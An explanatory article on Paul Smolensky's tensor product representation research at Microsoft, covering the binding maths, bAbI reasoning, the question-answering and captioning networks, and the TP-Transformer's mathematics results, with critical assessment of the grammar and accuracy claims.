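# Paul Smolensky at Microsoft Research: language systems built on tensor product representations

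## Smolensky's post at Microsoft and the tensor product representation

Paul Smolensky is a cognitive scientist who studies how a network of neurons, which holds only numbers, can process sentences, equations and other structures made of symbols. In the mid-2010s, while a professor at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, he began working with Microsoft Research in Redmond, Washington. There he and his colleagues built neural networks around the tensor product representation (TPR), a method he had published in 1990. A TPR encodes a structure, such as a sentence, as a vector (an array of numbers) from which each part of the structure can be recovered. The Microsoft networks used TPRs to answer questions, caption images and solve math problems.

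He had worked on both neural networks and symbols long before that. According to his Microsoft Research staff profile, *Paul Smolensky*, he trained in mathematical physics and then helped found the Parallel Distributed Processing group in San Diego, which led the neural network revival of the 1980s. He devised the network now known as the restricted Boltzmann machine and co-created Optimality Theory, a theory of grammar that linguists widely use to study speech sounds.

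### The record of the post

The earliest record of Smolensky's work at Microsoft is a series of talks he gave there while a professor at Johns Hopkins. In the abstract of the first, *Towards Understandable Neural Networks for High Level AI Tasks*, he called his results so far "purely theoretical" and said that current work at Microsoft was trying them on large practical problems. The announcement of the third talk dates it Friday, October 16, without a year. The weekday fits 2015, and his speaker biography already includes a 2015 professorship.

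Two papers followed that winter. *Reasoning in Vector Space* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2015) described the experiments, and *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) supplied the theory. Both list Smolensky's address as Johns Hopkins and his role at Microsoft as "Visiting Researcher". *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) and *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017) instead state that he did the work "on leave from Johns Hopkins University", and the second also lists a Microsoft e-mail address for him.

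Neither his profile nor any of these papers gives a start date. He must have moved from visitor to a longer stay between the start of 2016 and some point in 2017. A Microsoft project record, *Neuro-Symbolic Computation for Inference Reasoning* (2019), names Smolensky and Jianfeng Gao and lists December 20, 2016 as the project's start date, but it doesn't say when his appointment began.

Smolensky's titles vary by source. For *Whatmough Lecture XVIII*, which he gave in April 2025, Harvard University introduced him as Krieger-Eisenhower Professor at Johns Hopkins and Senior Principal Researcher in Microsoft's Deep Learning Group. A year later, the programme for IRDTA's AI school, *AIces 2026*, listed him as an emeritus professor with the same Microsoft title. Microsoft Research lists him on its undated profile as a "partner researcher" and "part-year" professor. The part-year wording probably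 predates his emeritus status, but the partner title could be older or newer than Senior Principal Researcher.

Gao has the longest documented involvement in the work of any of Smolensky's colleagues. He co-wrote the first two papers and the 2022 overview of the programme, and Microsoft Research's *Neurocompositional AI* project still lists him alongside Smolensky, with Gao now a Technical Fellow and Corporate Vice President. Li Deng, who founded Microsoft's Deep Learning Technology Center, co-wrote the papers of 2015 to 2017. He has been at the investment firm Citadel since May 2017, according to his biography at Constellation Research. Xiaodong He co-wrote the same papers. Moontae Lee, a Cornell student on a summer internship, was first author of the 2015 experiments. Hamid Palangi was first author of the 2017 question-answering paper, and Qiuyuan Huang was first author of the captioning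 paper. Roland Fernandez co-wrote the 2022 overview, and one version of the project's staff list gives his title as Principal Researcher.

### Binding and unbinding

Language networks turn each word into a vector. The simplest way to encode a whole sentence is to add its word vectors, but the sum doesn't depend on their order. In an example from Huang and colleagues, "Jay saw Kay" and "Kay saw Jay" therefore get the same vector.

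A TPR avoids this by treating the sentence as a set of pairs. Each pair consists of a filler, which is an element such as a word, and a role, which is the position that the element occupies. "Jay saw Kay" becomes Jay/subject, saw/verb, Kay/object. Fillers get vectors, as usual. The step peculiar to TPRs is that roles get vectors too. Binding joins a filler to its role with the tensor product, or outer product: multiply every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector and lay the results out in a grid. Adding up the grids for all the pairs gives the TPR of the sentence:

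$$\mathbf{s} = \sum_k \mathbf{f}_k \otimes \mathbf{r}_k$$

Small numbers make this concrete. Leave out the verb, and let Jay be (1, 2), Kay (3, 1), subject (1, 0) and object (0, 1). Then "Jay saw Kay" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

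Swapping the two names gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

so the two sentences now differ, whereas plain addition gives (4, 3) for both. Jay's numbers sit in the first column when Jay is the subject and in the second when Jay is the object. They are the same numbers in both places, so whatever a network has learned about Jay in one role is available in the other.

Unbinding runs the process backwards. To find out who the subject is, multiply the grid by the subject's role vector:

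$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

which is Jay. Multiplying by (0, 1) gives (3, 1), which is Kay. The recovery is exact because the two role vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and their dot product is 0. The object's contribution therefore drops out when we ask for the subject.

Role vectors that a network learns will rarely be so tidy. Suppose the subject is still (1, 0) but the object is (1, 1). The sentence becomes

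$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying by the subject's role vector now gives (4, 3), which is Jay and Kay added together, the very confusion that TPRs exist to prevent. The remedy is a separate unbinding vector for each role, chosen so that its dot product with its own role is 1 and with every other role is 0. For the subject that vector is (1, −1), and

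$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

is Jay again. For the object it is (0, 1), which returns Kay. To get all the unbinding vectors at once, write the role vectors as the columns of a matrix and invert it; the unbinding vectors are the rows of the inverse.

An inverse exists only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Two-number vectors allow at most two independent roles, so putting the verb back into the example would require role vectors of at least three numbers. Huang and colleagues point out that when the roles are dependent, the pseudo-inverse (a standard substitute where no true inverse exists) still gives approximate unbinding. Longer role vectors make the grid bigger, because its size is the product of the lengths of the role and filler vectors.

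The mathematics of TPRs leaves the choice of roles open. Smolensky and colleagues encode the string "acb" in two ways. One uses positions, so a fills the first position, c the second and b the third. The other uses neighbours, so c fills the role "preceded by a and followed by b", which is itself built from the vectors for a and b. Because a role or filler can itself be a structure, repeated binding can encode trees of any depth. Both encodings of "acb" are valid TPRs, so a claim that a network "contains a TPR" means little until someone specifies the roles.

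### Inference by matrix multiplication

An encoded sentence is useful only if a network can compute with it. The first Microsoft papers addressed reasoning, using bAbI, a set of twenty kinds of question about very simple stories that researchers at Facebook had generated by computer. A typical example is "Mary got the football. Mary travelled to the garden. Where is the football?"

Lee and colleagues noticed that most of the categories come down to one relation, that of a thing to whatever contains it. Mary's trip puts Mary in the garden. Picking up the football puts the football, in effect, "in" Mary. They gave every person, object and place a vector of length 1, and encoded each statement as the outer product of the thing and its container. With f for football, m for Mary and g for garden, the two statements are $fm^\top$ and $mg^\top$. Multiplying them gives

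$$(fm^\top)(mg^\top)=f(m^\top m)g^\top=fg^\top$$

which is the encoding of "the football is in the garden". The middle term is Mary's vector multiplied by itself, and for a vector of length 1 that is exactly 1, so it disappears. Had the second statement been about John, the middle term would have been the dot product of Mary and John. That is 0 if their vectors are orthogonal, and small if they are merely random vectors in a large space. The product would then have vanished or nearly so, and no false conclusion about the football would follow.

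The program uses unbinding to answer questions. To locate the football, it multiplies every stored statement by the football's vector and keeps the most recent result whose length is close to 1. If that result is a place, it is the answer, but if it is a person, as here, the program repeats the search with Mary's vector and finds the garden. When Mary drops the ball, the program stores "football in garden" as a new fact, so that her later walk to the kitchen doesn't change the ball's recorded location.

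The companion paper derives this shortcut from a more general method. Smolensky and colleagues write each fact as a product of four vectors (the relation, the thing, the place and the time) and a whole body of knowledge as the sum of such products. Rules of logic then become fixed operations on that sum. By transitivity, if the apple is with John and John is in the office, the apple is in the office. By persistence, things stay where they are from one moment to the next unless something moves them. Negation is subtraction, so "John dropped the apple" adds the negative of "the apple is with John", which cancels the copy that persistence carried forward. The program can omit the relation vector if a story has only one kind of relation, and the time vectors if it keeps facts in time order. Transitivity then becomes ordinary matrix multiplication.

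Lee and colleagues used a different method for the two bAbI categories that need more than one relation. For path-finding, they represented each compass direction as a matrix, with north the inverse of south. "The garden is south of the office" becomes $g=So$, and "the office is south of the bedroom" becomes $o=Sb$. Substituting gives $g=SSb$, hence $b=NNg$, so the way from the garden to the bedroom is north, then north. For relative position, they used matrices that stay the same when multiplied by themselves, because something below a thing that is below the square is also below the square.

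The method scored 100% on test questions in eighteen of the twenty categories, 99.8% in one and 99.5% in the other. Lee and colleagues trace the errors to stories whose official answers are inconsistent or whose evidence is ambiguous. The best earlier results with the same amount of training data were 72% on relative position and 36% on path-finding.

Smolensky and colleagues caution against comparing those numbers with the earlier results, because they programmed the inference by hand instead of having a system learn it. An off-the-shelf parser, which made no mistakes on such a small vocabulary, turned the English into relations. People chose the relations, the rules and the order of the steps. The training stories supplied names and answer formats, and nobody tuned any parameters on the answers. Lee and colleagues also concluded that bAbI is a poor test of reasoning ability, since so much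 of it reduces to a single rule.

The two papers show that, given the right encodings, vector arithmetic can carry out these inferences exactly, and each intermediate step has a readable meaning. They leave open whether a network trained on examples would learn such encodings. In *Learning to Reason with Third-Order Tensor Products*, Schlag and Schmidhuber (2018) later trained a network that learned its own encodings for the same stories.

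### One system or two

Ordinary programs already handle symbols well, but in *Neurocompositional computing*, Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022) propose two principles that they think human-level thought has to satisfy together. Under the Continuity Principle, information is encoded and processed in real numbers that can change by arbitrarily small amounts. This lets a network learn by gradual adjustment and apply what it learns about "lock" to "fasten", a word with a nearby vector. Under the Compositionality Principle, a complex thing is encoded by composing the encodings of its parts, and processed by composing the results for those parts. This is how someone who knows "lock" and "-able" understands "lockable".

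Smolensky and his colleagues argue that the older schools of AI could each do only half of what language requires. Symbolic programs could build "lockable" from "lock", but they could not get from "lock" to "fasten" because they treated the two words as unrelated tokens. Neural networks of the same period could relate words with similar meanings but had trouble building words from parts. The researchers credit today's Transformers with a limited form of both abilities, because attention links the words of a text into a kind of graph. But this graph exists only as a flow of data within one layer, and no encoding of it is available to later layers. A TPR would provide that encoding. Training can adjust a TPR because it is made of real numbers, and it has parts because it is a sum of filler-role pairs.

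Smolensky and colleagues argue against the obvious alternative, a hybrid that uses a neural network for perception and association and a separate symbolic program for logic. They write that such a design is "only viable if the various components of cognition can be cleanly separated", and they deny that they can be. Their best example is the French phrase *petit ami* ("boyfriend"). The t is silent in *petit* on its own, but speakers pronounce it before the vowel of *ami*, and linguists have long argued over which word it belongs to. A TPR can give the t a role partway between the end of the first word and the start of the second. According to the 2022 overview, analyses of this kind cover sound patterns that no single theory with all-or-nothing positions can. If a speech sound can belong to a structure by degrees, there is no obvious place to separate a neural module from a symbolic one.

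That argument is about human minds, and largely about speech sounds, so it bears less directly on engineering, where advocates of hybrids make much of their case. The best known of them is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Smolensky and colleagues cite both as a critic of plain neural networks and as a proponent of hybrids. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus described a simple network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even. It failed on odd numbers because none of the examples had a 1 in the last place. A symbolic program with a variable ("output whatever the input is") cannot make that mistake. Marcus favors keeping the symbolic machinery that already does this reliably and joining it to networks that are good at learning from raw data.

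More recent hybrids make cost and explainability part of the argument. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a purely symbolic solver for ARC-AGI-2, an abstract puzzle test. Alone, it scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, at a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the previous year's leading neural entry, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, and they report that the pair did better than either part alone. This is evidence of what a small computing budget can achieve. Because the two solvers only pool their answers, it doesn't address whether a single encoding has to be both continuous and compositional. A project described in Penn State University's *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* (2026) connects a neural network to a map of engineering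 rules so that the system can justify its recommendations to a plant engineer. Where experts have already written down the rules, there seems to be little reason to make a network relearn them as vectors.

The label "neurosymbolic" covers both camps. Smolensky used it for his own systems in a 2019 Microsoft Research blog post, *Next-generation architectures bridge gap between neural and symbolic representations with neural symbols*. In those systems, the symbols are patterns of activity inside the network. The camps disagree about whether symbols need a separate program, and the answer depends on whether a given task splits cleanly between network and program. A task that combines factory rules with sensor readings plausibly does. Ordinary language is a much better case for Smolensky, because choosing a word and building a sentence constrain each other at every step.

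Smolensky's own bAbI system was closer to a hybrid than the theory would suggest, because a parser handled the English and a hand-written program decided which matrices to multiply. Removing that division required training a network to choose its own fillers and roles. Palangi and Huang set out to do this in 2017 with TPRN, for answering questions, and TPGN, for captioning images.

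## What question-answering and captioning networks learned about grammar

TPRN learned from questions paired with answers, and TPGN from photographs paired with captions. Neither dataset labeled words as nouns, verbs or subjects. After training, Palangi, Huang and their colleagues looked for grammatical categories in the networks' internal vectors. Finding them would suggest that a network can develop something like the fillers and roles that people had supplied by hand for the bAbI system.

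### How TPRN encodes a word

TPRN (Tensor Product Recurrent Network) answers questions from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions that people wrote about some 500 Wikipedia articles. Every answer is a stretch of the article, so the network only has to mark where the answer starts and ends. Palangi and colleagues built TPRN from BiDAF, an existing six-layer system, by replacing the LSTM units in one layer with units that build TPRs. That layer reads the words in order and encodes each in its context.

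In the version they examined, the new layer has 100 symbols (its fillers) and 20 roles. Each is a vector of ten numbers, with no meaning before training. For every word, the layer computes one set of weights over the symbols and another over the roles, using the word itself and the encoding of the word before it. It blends the symbol vectors according to their weights, does the same with the role vectors, and binds the two blends together. If the columns of **S** are the symbol vectors, the columns of **R** are the role vectors, and $\mathbf{a}_S$ and $\mathbf{a}_R$ are the weights, the encoding of the word is

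$$\mathbf{v}=(\mathbf{S}\mathbf{a}_S)(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{a}_R)^\top=\mathbf{S}(\mathbf{a}_S\mathbf{a}_R^\top)\mathbf{R}^\top=\mathbf{S}\mathbf{B}\mathbf{R}^\top$$

Here **B** is a 100-by-20 grid of numbers, one for each pairing of a symbol with a role. If all the weight falls on symbol 27 and role 6, **B** contains a single 1, and **v** is the outer product of the vectors for that symbol and that role.

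Blending lets the network learn by small adjustments, but a word that is a little of everything would be hard to interpret. Palangi and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective for each set of weights:

$$Q(\mathbf{a})=\sum_i a_i^2(1-a_i)^2+\Big(\sum_i a_i^2-1\Big)^2$$

The first part is zero only if every weight is 0 or 1, and the second only if the squared weights add up to 1. Both are zero only when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. With three options, the penalty is 0 for a single choice (1, 0, 0), 0.375 for an even split between two (0.5, 0.5, 0), and 1 for two at full strength (1, 1, 0). The penalty is multiplied by 0.00001 in the objective and applies only during training, so the trained network's choices are close to but not exactly all-or-nothing.

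This is a modest use of TPRs. Each word gets a TPR containing one filler-role pair, and the layer never sums the pairs into a TPR of the whole sentence. The later layers, which come from BiDAF, don't unbind anything. Exact unbinding would be impossible anyway, because the twenty role vectors have only ten dimensions and so cannot be linearly independent.

### The accuracy of TPRN

On the SQuAD test set, TPRN answered 66.6% of the questions exactly right, compared with 67.1% for BiDAF. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 76.3, compared with 76.8 for BiDAF. Palangi and colleagues concluded that interpretability need not reduce performance. *Grammatically-Interpretable Learned Representations in Deep NLP Models* (Palangi, Huang and colleagues, 2017), a workshop abstract that presents TPRN and TPGN together, makes the same claim.

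The network with those scores had 600 symbols and 100 roles, but the one they interpreted had 100 symbols and 20 roles. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deep Learning of Grammatically-Interpretable Representations Through Question-Answering*, Palangi, Smolensky and colleagues (2017) reported that the smaller network scored 65.34% exact matches and an F1 of 74.86, against 68.0% and 77.3 for BiDAF. They acknowledged that interpretability had lowered the scores by a few points, but said they wanted a system good enough to be worth interpreting, not the best score. That is a fair answer, but the claim of no penalty relies on the accuracy of the larger network and the interpretability of the smaller one.

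### What the roles pick out

To interpret a role, Palangi and colleagues set a threshold for it and looked at which words in the questions exceeded that threshold. These are their main readings:

| Role | Reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Determiner | 96% of the words that strongly activated it were determiners; 70% of all uses of *a*, *an* and *the* activated it |
| 17 | Predicate | 82% of the words that selected it were verbs or adjectives; 4% of all verbs selected it |
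| 10 | Plural | Above the threshold for every *areas*, below it for every *area* |
| 6 | Subject, as opposed to object | High for 111 of 124 uses of *he* and all 77 of *they*; high for 1 of 27 uses of *him* and none of 34 of *them* |
| 1 | Question phrase | Covers stretches such as *how many teams* and *what kind of buildings* |

The determiner reading is fairly accurate in both directions. The predicate reading is accurate in only one direction: role 17 contains mostly predicates, but 96% of verbs go to other roles.

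Roles 6 and 10 are limited evidence that the network learned grammar, because it receives *he* and *him* as different words, and likewise *area* and *areas*. A role could separate them without representing subjects or plurals. Palangi and colleagues also used different thresholds for the two pronoun pairs, 0.52 for *he* and *him* and 0.18 for *they* and *them*. They chose pronouns because English marks the distinction between subject and object on no other words, but this marking also makes the test easy. A noun would have been a harder test because it keeps the same form in both positions.

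Role 1 makes more sense as a product of the task than as a piece of grammar. It covers *what kind of buildings*, which indicates the sort of answer a question-answering system should look for, but it also covers *which logo was* and *what was the American*, which are not phrases in any grammar. The role seems to run from the question word to roughly the next content word.

### "Doctor Who"

Better evidence comes from cases where the same words belong to different grammatical categories. The SQuAD questions often mention the television series *Doctor Who*. In "the first Doctor Who serial", the title is a proper noun. In "does the first Doctor Who see", it is a common noun, since there have been several Doctors. Palangi and colleagues noticed that TPRN assigned role 7 to the common nouns but not to the proper nouns. Treated as a classifier, role 7 made 7 errors in 185 cases, compared with 46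 for the Stanford tagger, a standard program for labelling parts of speech.

Almost all of the difference comes from the 167 proper nouns, where the tagger made 37 errors and role 7 made 2. On the 18 common nouns, the tagger made 9 errors and role 7 made 5. A rule that called every "Doctor Who" a name would have made 18 errors, compared with the tagger's total of 46, so the tagger is a weak baseline for this phrase. The comparison was also uneven, because the tagger has to label every word of any text under a fixed scheme, whereas the researchers picked role 7 out of twenty after looking at these same phrases. They report no test of it on other titles. The result shows that TPRN encodes the phrase differently according to context, but it is weak evidence that TPRN has learned more grammar than the tagger.

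The results for *Who* were similar. The tagger labelled it a question word in all 167 of its uses as a proper noun. TPRN gave it a role other than role 1 in 81% of those uses, and assigned role 1 to all 30 uses of *who* as a question word in sentences about the series.

A third comparison is less convincing. The tagger mislabeled *Doctor* as a verb in four of five occurrences of "to Doctor Who", and Palangi and colleagues credit TPRN with avoiding the mistake because role 17, the predicate role, stayed near zero. But only 4% of real verbs select role 17, so its absence is almost no evidence that a word isn't a verb.

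### What the symbols mean, and whether they explain errors

Palangi and colleagues expected the symbols to correspond to word meanings. They matched each of the 120,950 words in a validation set to its nearest symbol and read the resulting lists. Some of the lists are clear. Symbol 11 was the nearest match for 93.2% of the uses of *is* and 85.8% of *was*. The list for symbol 27 includes *printmaker*, *composer*, *mathematician* and *guitarist*, so they read it as "occupation", although it also includes *how* and *strict*.

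Other interpretations depend heavily on the reader's judgment. The researchers labelled symbol 55 "finance / property", and its word list has *price* and *value* near the top but also *city*, *town*, *village* and *detective*. They reported finding no coherent meaning for symbol 2, whose words include *phrase*, *wrong*, *God* and *nickname*.

Some of the coherence probably came from TPRN's input, which includes GloVe vectors. Another program had already learned these vectors from large amounts of text, and they place words with similar contexts close together. *Composer* and *guitarist* were likely neighbours before TPRN's training began. GloVe uses no grammatical labels, so nobody taught the network grammar explicitly, but we can't credit everything in the symbols to learning to answer questions. For the same reason, I would discount Palangi and colleagues' suggestion that their results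 make it more plausible that children acquire abstract grammar in a similar way.

The symbols for *who* are more informative, because this word also has several uses. The network assigned symbol 52 to all 1,062 cases in which *Who* opened a question and to the 18 in which the question word came later, so the symbol doesn't merely mark the first position. The network assigned symbol 98 to 126 uses of *Who* in a name, but mistakenly assigned symbol 52 to another 27.

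Palangi and colleagues tried to connect those mistakes to wrong answers. When asked what type or genre of TV show *Doctor Who* is, TPRN gave *Who* the question-word symbol and answered "Time Lord", which would make sense if the question were about who somebody is. It made this type of error in four of nine cases (44%), compared with 9% when *Who* had the proper-noun symbol. Smolensky and colleagues later wrote that the network was five times more likely to answer incorrectly after the internal mistake.

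The original count doesn't clearly support that restatement. Palangi and colleagues describe the nine as "errors total", which would make 44% a share of the wrong answers rather than an error rate. They also attribute the nine to symbol 25, their relative-pronoun symbol, although the example involves symbol 52. On any reading, the argument rests on four wrong answers. An awkward question could also have caused both the wrong symbol and the wrong answer. Changing the symbol and rerunning the question would have tested the explanation directly, and Smolensky's group later edited the internal vectors of other networks. Palangi and colleagues describe this kind of error analysis as "in its infancy".

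### TPGN and captions

TPRN binds words as it reads them, while TPGN (Tensor Product Generation Network) produces a caption by repeated unbinding. Given a TPR of "Jay saw Kay", a program could write the sentence by unbinding the subject, then the verb, then the object. Each step requires an encoding of the sentence and the right unbinding vector.

Huang and colleagues gave each job to its own LSTM. The first starts from a vector of image features and holds a grid of numbers, $\mathbf{S}_t$, which serves as the plan for the words still to come. The second emits an unbinding vector, $\mathbf{u}_t$. Multiplying them gives

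$$\mathbf{f}_t=\mathbf{S}_t\mathbf{u}_t$$

and a final step compares $\mathbf{f}_t$ with the stored vectors of 8,791 words to choose the next one. Both LSTMs receive the chosen word and each other's state, and the cycle repeats until the caption is complete.

Smolensky and his colleagues trained TPGN on 113,287 images from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, and tested it on 5,000 others. TPGN scored 0.305 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words, compared with 0.292 for an LSTM captioner using the same kind of image features. On CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive wording, TPGN scored 0.909 and the LSTM scored 0.889. TPGN had slightly more parameters than the LSTM and took about 50% longer to train.

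These are small gains over a plain LSTM, which Huang and colleagues considered the fair comparison because TPGN replaces the LSTM at the core of a captioner. They acknowledged that newer systems did better by other means, such as richer image features. *Attentive Tensor Product Learning* (2019), a follow-up by Huang, Deng and colleagues without Smolensky, reports scores of 0.330 and 1.012 for one of those systems, SCN-LSTM from 2017. According to the 2022 overview, the captioning work set a new state of the art, but for TPGN itself this is true only in comparison with plain LSTMs.

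To see what the unbinding vectors encode, Huang and colleagues collected about 1.2 million of them from the training images and sorted them into two groups with a clustering program that was given no information about grammar. One group produced noun-like words (nouns, pronouns, articles and adjectives) and the other produced verb-like words (verbs, prepositions, conjunctions and adverbs). On the test captions, 96.9% of nouns, 95.8% of verbs, and 96.0% of prepositions and conjunctions came from the expected group. The figure for adjectives was lower, at 88.0%. The first word of a caption, always a determiner, could come from either group.

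Sorting the vectors into ten groups showed more detail, though the researchers read only 100 captions by hand for this analysis. The caption "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink" used groups 2, 3, 8, 9, 7, 0, 1 and 7, in that order. Group 2 always produced the first word and group 3 the second, whatever their part of speech. From the third word on, the group depended on grammar instead of position. Group 7 produced 88% nouns and group 9 produced 90% determiners. Verbs had no group of their own. The closest was group 8, which produced 37% verbs and 36% prepositions.

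*Tensor Product Generation Networks* (Huang, Smolensky and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, also reports recurring sequences of groups. One long pattern, roughly a noun phrase followed by a preposition and another noun phrase, appeared in 27% of the captions the researchers read. They used the two-part design to explain why TPGN often repeated words, as in "a kitchen with a stove and a stove". They attributed this to the first LSTM not having properly learned to erase a word from the plan once TPGN had written it. They suggested changes to the network or its training that might help, but did not report testing them.

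### Naming roles after the fact

Huang and colleagues interpret TPGN by assuming that an unbinding vector has the same meaning as the role it unbinds. That makes sense if the plan is a TPR, but they acknowledge that TPGN "is not constrained to literally learn TPRs". Training could have produced any plan and any vector whose product gives the right word.

They answer that the design makes it possible for the network to learn TPRs, and that the unbinding vectors give indirect evidence of how close it came. The two-way split is real and covers thousands of captions. But any system that writes one word at a time has to keep track of what kind of word comes next, and the second LSTM receives the previous word as input. In captions, a noun or an adjective nearly always follows *a*. A network could produce noun-like and verb-like groups from such patterns alone, without storing any filler-role pairs.

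TPRN does not have this problem, because its formula makes every word encoding a TPR. But the formula does not guarantee that the roles are grammatical, and the researchers named the roles after seeing which words the network assigned to each. With 20 roles, 100 symbols and an adjustable threshold for each role, some matches with familiar categories are to be expected. Palangi and colleagues reply that they predicted in advance that symbols would track meaning and roles would track grammar, though they could not predict what each role would do. They also argue that good language networks should converge on the regularities that linguists have described, much as vision networks tend to learn similar early features.

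The second reply has some support. Smolensky and colleagues note that the links between words in ordinary Transformers also partly match the relations of linguistic theory. But if networks without TPRs arrive at grammatical categories too, then finding such categories in TPRN is no evidence that TPRs produced them. It is clearer that the TPR design made the categories easier to look for, since researchers could examine twenty numbered roles instead of a mass of unlabelled activity.

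In the 2019 follow-up, Huang and colleagues trained a related network to reproduce newspaper sentences, then trained a second network to predict parts of speech from the first network's unbinding vectors. The second network labelled 97.3% and 97.4% of words correctly on two test sets, compared with 97.2% and 97.3% for the Stanford tagger. This time the labels came from an existing annotated collection, so the researchers could not fit the categories to the results. But the second network was a capable LSTM that read each sentence in both directions, and it also received the words themselves. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show how much of the grammar came from the unbinding vectors.

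## How the later systems scored on accuracy and generalization

From 2019 on, Smolensky and his collaborators tested whether TPRs improve a network's performance, which naming roles after training can't show. They built systems that solved math problems, wrote short programs and summarized articles, and compared them with similar networks without TPRs. The scores are now dated, because most of the comparison networks were LSTMs or small Transformers trained from scratch, and general-purpose language models have since far surpassed them in mathematics and programming. The comparisons are still useful for working out how much the TPR design contributed.

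### The TP-Transformer

In a Transformer, every position in the text holds a vector, and each layer updates it with information from other positions. Components called attention heads fetch this information. For each head, a position produces a query vector, and all positions produce key and value vectors. The head compares the query with every key, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values.

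Suppose the 5 in 2/5 fetches information from the slash. The only label on that information is which head fetched it, and a layer has just a handful of heads. Schlag, Fernandez and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, replaced this fixed set of labels with a vector. In their TP-Transformer, each head also computes a role vector $\mathbf{r}_t$ from the state of the position doing the fetching. The fetched sum is the filler, and the head binds the two:

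$$\mathbf{b}_t=\Big(\sum_i \alpha_{t,i}\,\mathbf{v}_i\Big)\odot\mathbf{r}_t$$

Here $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on position $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its value vector, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The layer transforms the bindings from its eight heads and adds them up, so later layers receive the relation along with the content.

The number-by-number product is a compressed tensor product. The vectors in each head have 64 numbers, so a full tensor product would be a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 numbers. The TP-Transformer keeps only the 64 on the diagonal, which loses information. In the earlier example, with Jay as (1, 2), Kay as (3, 1), subject as (1, 0) and object as (0, 1), "Jay saw Kay" becomes (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and "Kay saw Jay" becomes (3, 0) + (0, 2) = (3, 2). The sentences still differ, but the first loses Jay's 2, and no unbinding vector can recover it.

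Schlag and colleagues argue that a trained network can do better than these arbitrary numbers. If the right matrices first transform the fillers and roles, multiplying the results number by number gives the best 64-number compression of a head's tensor products. Training already adjusts such matrices. The argument shows that good weights exist, but training may not find them.

Schlag and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect role vectors to help. If a collects information from b, c collects from d, and a position in the next layer collects from both a and c, a stripped-down Transformer with one head and no other processing produces a plain sum of the four contributions. The sum would be the same if a had collected from d and c from b, so this model could not distinguish (a/b)/(c/d) from (a/d)/(c/b). Role vectors make the two results different, because b's contribution now carries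 a's role and d's carries c's. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that a full Transformer has other heads and nonlinear layers that might also separate the two cases, so the size of the benefit has to be measured by experiment.

### From 76% to 84% in mathematics

Smolensky and his colleagues tested the TP-Transformer on the Mathematics Dataset, a computer-generated collection of 56 kinds of problem in algebra, arithmetic, calculus, probability and other areas. The network reads a question such as "Calculate 66.6*12.14" one character at a time and must produce the exact answer. An extra set of extrapolation problems further tests generalization.

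| Model | Parameters | Training steps | Main test | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, earlier published result | 30 million | 500,000 | 76.00% | 50.00% |
| Transformer, new training run | 44.2 million | 700,000 | 77.42% | 52.00% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.2 million | 700,000 | 80.67% | 52.48% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.2 million | 1.7 million | 84.24% | 55.40% |

Microsoft Research announced that the TP-Transformer had raised the state of the art from 76% to 84%. Of the 8.24-point gain, 1.42 points came from training a larger ordinary Transformer, 3.25 from switching to the TP-Transformer at the same number of steps, and 3.57 from training the TP-Transformer for another million steps. The paper gives no result for an ordinary Transformer trained for 1.7 million steps. The ordinary Transformer gained about two points between 500,000 and 700,000 steps, so it would probably have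 improved with more training too.

The 3.25 points are the best estimate of what the design contributed, though they include the effect of 11% more parameters. On extrapolation, the TP-Transformer was slightly behind at 500,000 steps and led by only 0.48 points at 700,000. If explicit roles had taught the network general rules of algebra, we would expect it to have a clear lead on extrapolation.

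A later analysis of the two models, *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021), reports a much larger gap on mixed arithmetic, 83% against 61%. But it compares the TP-Transformer after 1.7 million steps with the ordinary Transformer after 700,000, and it notes that the differences in size and training may have caused the gap.

To see what the roles encoded, Schlag and colleagues took 128 mixed arithmetic problems, collected the role vectors from one randomly chosen head in the encoder's last layer, and sorted them into twenty groups with a clustering program. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into different groups. When one fraction was divided by another, the roles flipped for the second fraction, so its denominator got the same role as the first fraction's numerator. This matches the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying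 by its inverse. According to Microsoft Research, the 5 in 2/5 + 3/7 receives information from the first slash, where it is the denominator.

These roles make more sense for the task than many in TPRN, the earlier question-answering network, but the evidence comes from one head in one layer. Nobody changed a digit's role to see whether the answer would change.

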